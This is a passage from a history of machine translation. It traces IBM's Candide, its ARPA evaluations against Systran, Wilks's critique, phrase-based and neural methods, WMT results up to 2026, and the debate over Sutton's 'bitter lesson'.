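Professional translators graded the output in the first round, in July 1992. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993) reported in *Evaluation of Machine Translation* that ratings by people who knew only English took less time and distinguished better between systems. The organizers adopted these ratings for 1993 and used them to rescore the 1992 output. The 1992 scores cover only the six articles originally in French.

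*Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 round. Each system translated 22 texts of 300 to 500 words, 14 on mergers and acquisitions and 8 on general news. Eleven native English speakers rated the translations for fluency and adequacy, both from 1 to 5. For fluency, they rated how well formed each sentence was. For adequacy, they rated how much of the meaning of a professional translation, divided into fragments of about 11 words, was present in the corresponding machine translation, fragment by fragment. The organizers averaged the ratings and divided by five.

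| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 | Time 1992 | Time 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 | – | – |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 | – | – |
| Translator with Candide's draft | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.688 | 0.625 |
| Translator alone | – | 0.833 | – | 0.840 | 1 | 1 |

In 1993, Candide's English read slightly better than Systran's but conveyed less of the original. Ratings from 1 to 5 were converted to scores from 0.2 to 1, so Candide's fluency score corresponds to an average rating of 2.9, compared with 2.7 for Systran. For adequacy, Candide averaged about 3.4 and Systran about 3.7. In a comprehension test that year, readers of Systran's translations answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 72.9% for readers of Candide's.

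This pattern fits the system's design. The group could train the language model on any English text, and in the year before the 1993 test it had added 100 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and the news agency UPI. The parallel text came mostly from Parliament, where mergers and acquisitions are presumably a rarer subject. But the added text cannot fully explain the pattern, because Candide's lead in fluency was no larger in 1993 than in 1992.

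The last two rows of the table concern Transman, a workstation that showed a translator the French text and Candide's draft side by side, with a text editor and an automated dictionary. In 1993, translators using it needed 62.5% of the time that unaided translation took. Their translations were at least as good, if the two published scores for unaided translation are the 1993 fluency and adequacy scores. They probably are, since White and O'Connell found that post-edited translations were better than manual ones in adequacy and very slightly better in fluency. But the translators were novices of varying skill, usually students. White, O'Connell and O'Mara explained in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (1994) that the organizers stopped testing human-assisted translation because they could not separate the translation engine's contribution from that of the translator and the surrounding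 software.

In January 1994, more commercial systems took part. The best French system, Socatra's XLT, beat Candide in fluency (0.554 to 0.524), adequacy (0.786 to 0.638) and comprehension (0.851 to 0.781). The organizers had changed the scale to start at zero. On the old scale Candide would have scored about 0.62 for fluency and 0.71 for adequacy, an improvement on 1993, though the texts and judges were different. Systran, which had beaten Candide the year before, came last in comprehension with 0.684, so a single round with some 20 texts is weak evidence of how the systems compare.

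The next round began in August 1994 and used 100 general news texts. *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings* (Babych and Hartley, 2004) gives the scores of four of the French systems. Systran now led Candide in fluency (0.508 to 0.455) and still led in adequacy (0.789 to 0.677). Candide was second of the four in fluency and last in adequacy. One of the news texts mentioned 38 *chefs d'entreprise*, or heads of companies, under judicial investigation. Systran translated the phrase as "heads of undertaking", which is clumsy but understandable. Candide produced "counts of company", perhaps because a *chef d'accusation* is a count in an indictment.

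White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, still considered Candide "comparable to the mature production systems". He also noticed that the systems with the most training did best, whether that training was decades of dictionary work or a huge parallel corpus, and asked how much of their success, if any, came from the basic approach. The evaluations could not settle this because they compared a research project a few years old with a product on the market since the 1970s, and each had resources the other lacked.

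In *Whether Something Works*, a history of the debate over statistical translation, Mitchell objects to the evaluations for a different reason. She argues that ARPA helped guarantee the success of statistical systems by comparing machines with each other instead of with human translators. ARPA did want to measure algorithms rather than their usefulness to translators. But the 1993 judges also rated human translations, and Candide's scores were not clearly better than Systran's in any round.

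### Stone soup

The group had presented its rewriting rules at a 1992 conference in Montreal whose theme was the conflict between "empiricists" and "rationalists". According to Mitchell, Robert Mercer of IBM asked in a keynote address whether rationalist machine translation was a cargo cult "or just plain snake oil". Yorick Wilks, who had worked on meaning-based translation since the 1970s, gave the keynote for the rationalist side.

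The published version, *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994), takes its title from the folk tale of a traveler who claims to make soup from a stone and gets other people to supply the real ingredients. Wilks argued that with statistics alone IBM had translated about 40% of sentences correctly and had got no further. Since then the group had added tables of word endings, sense labels and a transfer architecture, and was using or planning to use dictionaries. Wilks wrote that "all flavor and progress" now came from features of systems like his own, and that IBM's attacks on those systems were in bad faith.

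The rise from 39 to 60 sentences supports Wilks's view that the trimmings were valuable, but not his view of where they all came from, because IBM derived its sense labels and the weights in its finer models statistically. The comparison also does not show that purely statistical methods had reached their limit, because the group did not test more data or better models without the grammar rules.

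The charge of bad faith is weaker. Way points out in *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* (2009) that the group wrote in 1988 that it was "keeping an open mind" about grammar, and in 1990 that it hoped to base later models on grammars of both languages. DellaPietra and DellaPietra described the project's philosophy as combining statistics from bilingual text with the linguistic knowledge of human experts, within a probabilistic framework. On this view, the system could use any kind of knowledge as long as probabilities decided between the candidate translations. Mercer's snake oil remark represented this position poorly, though, and it is understandable that Wilks took the remark at face value.

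Wilks also predicted a ceiling for purely statistical methods, but his most practical objection was economic. Few of the languages that needed machine translation had a corpus like the Hansard, and producing one by hand would have been very expensive. Systran already did fairly well on the languages that had one. By Wilks's account, IBM also took about four years to bring Candide to a level that Systran's French–English system had reached in three or four. He expected IBM to reply that it had built a factory for translation systems and could do the next language much faster.

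IBM did not get to prove this. White and colleagues mention plans for a Spanish–English Candide, but Pangloss and Lingstat, not Candide, each added a second language in August 1994. Ney (2013), a researcher in statistical translation, noted in a lecture that IBM had results only for French to English.

Despite his criticism, Wilks thought the group had done the field a service. He described its work as partly automating the way people built Systran, with statistical surveys replacing laborious correction. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had spent too little time on acquiring dictionaries and rules automatically.

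### The group and the linguists

Way blames part of the hostility on how the group presented its work. In its 1988 paper, the group sought cooperation and left out the algorithms to avoid interrupting the ideas. In its 1993 paper, it expected readers to be comfortable with Lagrange multipliers and partial differentiation. Way thinks this set the tone for a research community that no longer felt the need to explain itself to linguists or translators.

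The talks were apparently blunter than the papers. Pierre Isabelle, a Canadian researcher, told Way that Peter Brown had said at a 1988 conference that statistics was about to eradicate rule-based translation research, though Isabelle was not completely sure of the occasion. "We were all flabbergasted," he recalled. Brown denied that he would have said such a thing. Jelinek's often-quoted remark that his system improved every time he fired a linguist also dates from these years, but Way believes it was about speech recognition.

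Brown told Way that the aim had been to get the mathematics right so that people who knew linguistics could take over: "it's not math or linguistics, but math and linguistics". Way thinks that statistical systems with syntax would have arrived ten years earlier if both sides had understood this, and he partly blames linguists. The 1992 paper was at least an attempt to reach them, though Way considers it a weak one. It described Candide in the terms of rule-based translation and used a comic dialogue between Galileo's characters Simplicio and Salviati to explain the difficulty of finding words in a text.

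Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992), a short trade report, found no clear sign that IBM would turn the Candide research into a product. When another researcher asked Mercer how he would deal with the remaining errors, he answered, "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not."

By March 1994, Brown and Mercer had left for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund on Long Island. The stock market was the other problem that Mercer and Jelinek had come up with on their walks. Stephen and Vincent Della Pietra stayed to lead the project, and planned a faster decoder and a new version of Candide with richer intermediate structures. The system took part in the ARPA round that ended in November 1994. The Della Pietras later joined Renaissance too. Brown, who still had the 1988 referee's report on his office wall after fourteen years in finance, eventually became the firm's chief executive.

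## The displacement of rule-based translation and the bitter lesson, 1995–2026

The Candide group had published its equations, but other researchers had no convenient software for using them. In 1999, Al-Onaizan, Curin and colleagues, in *Statistical Machine Translation*, called statistics "still very much a minority approach". They thought this was partly because few computational linguists knew the mathematics. The lack of shared tools was a bigger obstacle, since anyone with a new idea had to build most of a translation system to test it.

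They spent six weeks that summer at Johns Hopkins University writing a free toolkit called Egypt. Its training program, GIZA, implemented Models 1 to 3 from the 1993 paper. Memory had become cheap enough for GIZA to learn every word in its Hansard text, including words that occurred only once, which IBM had replaced with a marker. Near the end, the team built a Chinese–English system in a single day. Wilks had expected IBM to reply that it had built a factory for translation systems, and the one-day build supported that claim, although it did not show that the system translated well. Franz Josef Och, a member of the team, later extended GIZA into GIZA++, which was the standard aligner for more than a decade.

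### Phrases, automatic scores and the end of Systran at Google

Phrase-based systems can translate a phrase such as "high and dry" as a unit, which IBM's models could not, and they use IBM models only to find word alignments. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes a simple version. A program aligns each sentence pair twice, once in each direction, because an IBM model lets one word produce several words but never lets several words together produce one. It keeps the connections that both alignments share and adds some neighboring ones. Then it collects every pair of word sequences whose words connect only to each other.

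In *il ne mange pas* ("he does not eat"), for example, "not" connects to *ne* and *pas*, and "eat" to *mange*. The program can extract *ne mange pas* with "not eat", but cannot extract *ne* with "not", because that would leave out *pas*. A decoder that uses such phrases gets many idioms and much of the local word order right without a separate model for them.

Koehn and colleagues found that phrases of up to three words brought most of the benefit, and that more accurate word alignments made little difference. Restricting the system to phrases that a grammar recognizes as units made the translations worse. This restriction excluded useful pairs such as German *es gibt* and English "there is".

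Faster testing also helped. The ARPA evaluations had needed panels of readers, which is impractical for a researcher who tries a new idea every day. In 2002 Papineni and colleagues, also at IBM's Watson center, proposed an automatic score in *BLEU*. It compares the output with one or more human translations:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the human translation, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. BP penalizes output that is too short.

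A sentence from IBM's 1990 pilot shows how crude BLEU is. The machine wrote "It is still very simple" where the Hansard had "Yet it is very simple". Four of the five words match, and so do two of the four word pairs, but no three-word sequence does, so the score is zero although the translation is fine. BLEU is meant for whole test sets, where a zero on one sentence matters less. From 2003 researchers also used it to set the weights of a system's components automatically.

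The most lopsided contest between rules and statistics came in a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. Google, which had hired Och, scored 0.51 on BLEU for Arabic to English, to Systran's 0.11. For Chinese to English, the scores were 0.35 and 0.15. BLEU probably exaggerated the gap. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that BLEU underrated Systran relative to human judgments.

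Google's public translation service relied on Systran before the company introduced its own statistical system for Arabic in April 2006. Google dropped Systran for its other languages in October 2007. One technical reason for the switch was the scale of the training data. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), by Brants and colleagues at Google, describes a model trained on about two trillion words of text to predict each word from the four before it. BLEU scores kept rising as the team added text.

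The change took longer for some languages. In 2009, human judges at WMT, an annual evaluation that began in 2006, still ranked rule-based systems among the best for English to German. By 2013, however, *Beyond bitext* (Lopez and Post) treated statistical translation as the dominant approach and listed its hidden assumptions: plenty of parallel text, even more text in the target language, formal writing, and a target language with few word endings. An anonymous online service had come first in 18 of the 34 WMT language tasks from 2010 to 2013, which Lopez and Post attributed to industrial-scale engineering.

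### Learned attention and language models

Phrase-based systems choose each phrase with little regard for the rest of the sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio proposed an alternative in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their neural network represents each source word, together with its surroundings, as a list of numbers h_j. Before writing the t-th word of the translation, it gives every source word a weight α_tj and calculates the weighted average

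c_t = Σ_j α_tj h_j.

The weights add up to 1 and act as a soft alignment, which researchers call attention. The corresponding probabilities in IBM's Model 2 depend only on word positions and sentence lengths, while attention also depends on the words themselves and the translation generated so far. Training adjusts the weights along with the rest of the network to make the correct translation more probable. The network models Pr(e|f) directly, without Bayes' theorem or a separate language model.

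The new method did not immediately outperform phrase-based translation. On English to French, the network scored 28.5 on BLEU (here out of 100), and a standard phrase-based system scored 33.3. On sentences without unknown words, the network was slightly ahead, 36.2 to 35.6. Its weakness was a vocabulary of only 30,000 words. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch presented a remedy in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2016). Their program splits rare words into frequent pieces, which it finds by counting letter sequences. IBM had needed tables of word endings to relate the forms of *manger*, and splitting words this way often achieves something similar without them.

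In 2016 Google began to replace its phrase-based system with a neural one, which made about 60% fewer errors on average in side-by-side tests on simple sentences. Systran introduced neural translation the same year. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues at Google presented the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The transformer uses attention throughout and processes all the words of a training sentence in parallel, which suits modern chips. They tested it mainly on translation, but it also became the basis of large language models.

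Large language models learn to predict text of all kinds, and they can translate when asked. WMT's organizers marked the change by giving *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024) the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". Parallel text remained relevant, however. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found more than 30 million translated pairs that had ended up by accident in the training data of Google's model PaLM.

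Researchers still use IBM-style aligners, but mostly for supporting tasks. fast_align (2013) is a simplified Model 2, and eflomal combines ideas from the IBM models with the hidden Markov model. Both can be used to transfer labels or formatting from a text to its translation, and Mozilla has used both to train the small translation models that run inside the Firefox browser. Since about 2020, aligners that compare word representations from neural networks have often been more accurate.

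### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 WMT evaluation covered 60 systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 submitted systems used large language models. For most language pairs, professional translators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them.

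| Translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Czech → German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English → Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English → Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| English → Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English → Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English → Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English → Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The human translators were professionals, but nobody had revised their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require, so a machine that outscored them does not necessarily translate better than the best people. Systran scored 75.6 in English to Japanese, well below the leaders. French, Candide's source language, was not on the list, so the results cannot be compared directly with those of the 1990s.

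Kocmi and colleagues called the Maasai translations largely unusable and noted that systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored below 10 too, and the annotators agreed with one another less than for any other language with a published agreement figure. The reference translations, the judging or both were evidently flawed, so the score is a poor measure of the systems.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reported similar confusion between languages. The researchers had several models translate the WMT26 test documents and used automatic quality scores to choose the best version of each. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 of the chosen versions were in another language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian. The scoring programs had given high scores to fluent text in a related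 or neighboring language with far more training data. Penalizing the wrong language solved this, but the scores were unreliable in other ways. They favored a specialized model, TranslateGemma. Human judges gave its chosen documents 54 points, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5's and 81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Automatic scoring had helped statistical systems improve quickly, but it was now a poor guide to which of the best translations people would prefer.

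Human translation from scratch ranked first in the WMT26 human evaluation, according to Kanojia and colleagues' analysis. The ranking is rough because the judges scored different systems on different texts, and only 6 of the 16 language pairs in the analysis had human versions. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machines surpassed the human reference in accuracy, but that the order of systems changes with the evaluation method. For languages with plenty of data, the best systems are thus close enough to professional translators that which of them ranks higher can depend on the test design.

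One of the strongest WMT26 entries improved its translations by using more computation on each text. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model wrote a series of revised drafts, and language models then compared the drafts in pairs and voted for the best.

### The case for data over knowledge

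Long before language models, Church and Mercer drew a general lesson from such changes in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora* (1993), using IBM's early work on speech. The IBM group had inherited a recognizer with hand-set bonuses and penalties that got 35% of test sentences right. Estimating these values from recordings raised the figure to 82–83%. The group then removed expert knowledge from the system. With a single pronunciation for each word, it still got 75% right. With no pronunciations, so that it treated "through" as a string of separately sounded letters, it got 43%.

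Church and Mercer stressed that even the crippled system beat the original. By the same figures, the pronunciations added 32 percentage points, so knowledge about words remained valuable after training. Training was most successful at replacing the experts' guesses about numbers.

Their slogan, "more data are better data", came from dictionary-making. The word "imaginable" never occurred in the carefully balanced, million-word Brown Corpus, but it occurred 15 times in 18 million words of Hansard. They were more cautious about translation, and wrote that the statistical approach might yet fail for the reasons Noam Chomsky and others gave in the 1950s. They attributed the revival of statistics to cheaper computers, more available text and, perhaps most importantly, a new emphasis on measurable results.

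That caution was gone by 2009, when Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Their two main examples were translation and speech recognition. They thought neither task was easy, but people translate and transcribe for their own purposes every day, and so produce examples of exactly what the machine should do. Nobody outside a research project labels sentences with grammatical structures, so systems that need such labels have much less to learn from.

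The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton gave the idea its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that building in human knowledge helps in the short term but then plateaus and even hinders progress, and that breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning because these can use ever cheaper computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He never mentions translation, and comes closest when he says that the success of statistics in speech recognition led to a major change in "all of natural language processing", gradually over decades.

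Machine translation fits much of Sutton's account. Candide's grammar rules helped in the short term, Koehn and colleagues' grammatical restriction made translations worse, and each new approach used more computation than the last. But Sutton emphasizes computation, while Halevy and colleagues emphasize data. Computation gets cheaper whether or not anyone works on translation, whereas a parallel corpus grows only when people translate, so IBM could not have replaced the Hansard with more processors.

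The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that people had moved their ingenuity elsewhere without doing away with it. Image recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Brooks also pointed out that people learn from far fewer examples, and that computing power was no longer growing as it used to. His first objection applies to translation too, since phrases, attention and subword units were all human ideas. But unlike Systran's 70 dictionary entries for "in", each is a general design that works for thousands of words and many languages. Sutton accepts some built-in structure of this kind, such as the convolutions in image networks, so the dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge.

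Sutton has questioned whether language models fit his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they use massive computation but said they also put in a lot of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake he had described. By that standard, Candide made the same mistake, because it learned to translate from the work of parliamentary translators and also used hand-written rules. The history of translation therefore gives little support to Sutton's stricter version of the lesson, since every successful statistical system has depended on human text.

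### Wilks's forecasts

Wilks made the most specific predictions on the other side, and in 1994 he expected purely statistical methods to reach a ceiling. He argued in part that IBM had claimed only about 80% correct alignments, and asked how translation could do better than that. Koehn and colleagues' results countered this argument fairly early, since better alignments hardly improved their translations. A system that learns from millions of sentence pairs can tolerate many individual errors.

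Wilks also considered it impractical to model sequences of more than three words. He wrote that if there could be chains 75,000 words long, generating whole novels would be trivial. Google's 2007 model disproved the literal claim by using five-word sequences, which its scale made possible. But Wilks was right that counting would not go much further, because most long sequences never occur twice. Candide had already had this problem with trigrams. Neural networks avoid it by representing similar contexts similarly instead of looking up each sequence in a table, so they can apply what they have learned to new contexts. In May 2023 Anthropic extended the context of its model Claude to 100,000 tokens, or word pieces. It put this at about 75,000 words, the length Wilks had used as an absurd example.

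In the same essay, Wilks suggested that nobody could seriously imagine a purely statistical program that summarized texts or answered questions. This looked reasonable for a long time. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined statistics with a hand-built grammar by Michael McCord, whose symbolic work at IBM Wilks had mentioned. By 2020, language models could do both tasks without hand-written rules. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test from what it had learned in training. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, described a model trained with human ratings. People preferred its summaries of online posts to the ones the posters had written. Neural networks do have internal representations, so Wilks could still have said that he was right about the need for them. But the networks learn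 their own, and he had expected people to design or extract them in symbolic form.

Wilks's hardest example was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". French *plusieurs* ("several") has the same form for both genders, but a translator into Spanish must choose between masculine *varios* and feminine *varias*. The choice depends on knowing that people who are shot at tend to fall. Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method that would get this right. He conceded that a large enough corpus would contain statistical traces of anything, but doubted that anyone could collect or use so much data.

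Tests of similar sentences show which methods proved him wrong. In *Wino-X* (2021), Emelin and Sennrich gave neural translation systems sentences in which the right pronoun depends on common sense. The systems did very badly, so attention and parallel text were evidently not enough. Kocijan and colleagues reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that large language models had meanwhile passed 90% on the English test of this kind. They cautioned that a high score did not prove general common sense. The language models probably did better because they learned from general text, which contains much more about what happens to people who are shot at than parliamentary debates do. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues still found errors in gender choice and agreement in translations for some language pairs.

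Wilks's economic objection, the shortage of parallel text, has held up better than his technical ones. The Kazakh and Belarusian results show that the shortage still matters, and people still write rules for languages with little parallel text. The *WMT26* conference program lists a system for North Sámi and English built from dictionaries and rules with Apertium, an open-source toolkit for rule-based translation. Another entry gives a language model explicit linguistic knowledge, and a third adds a dictionary for translation into Belarusian.
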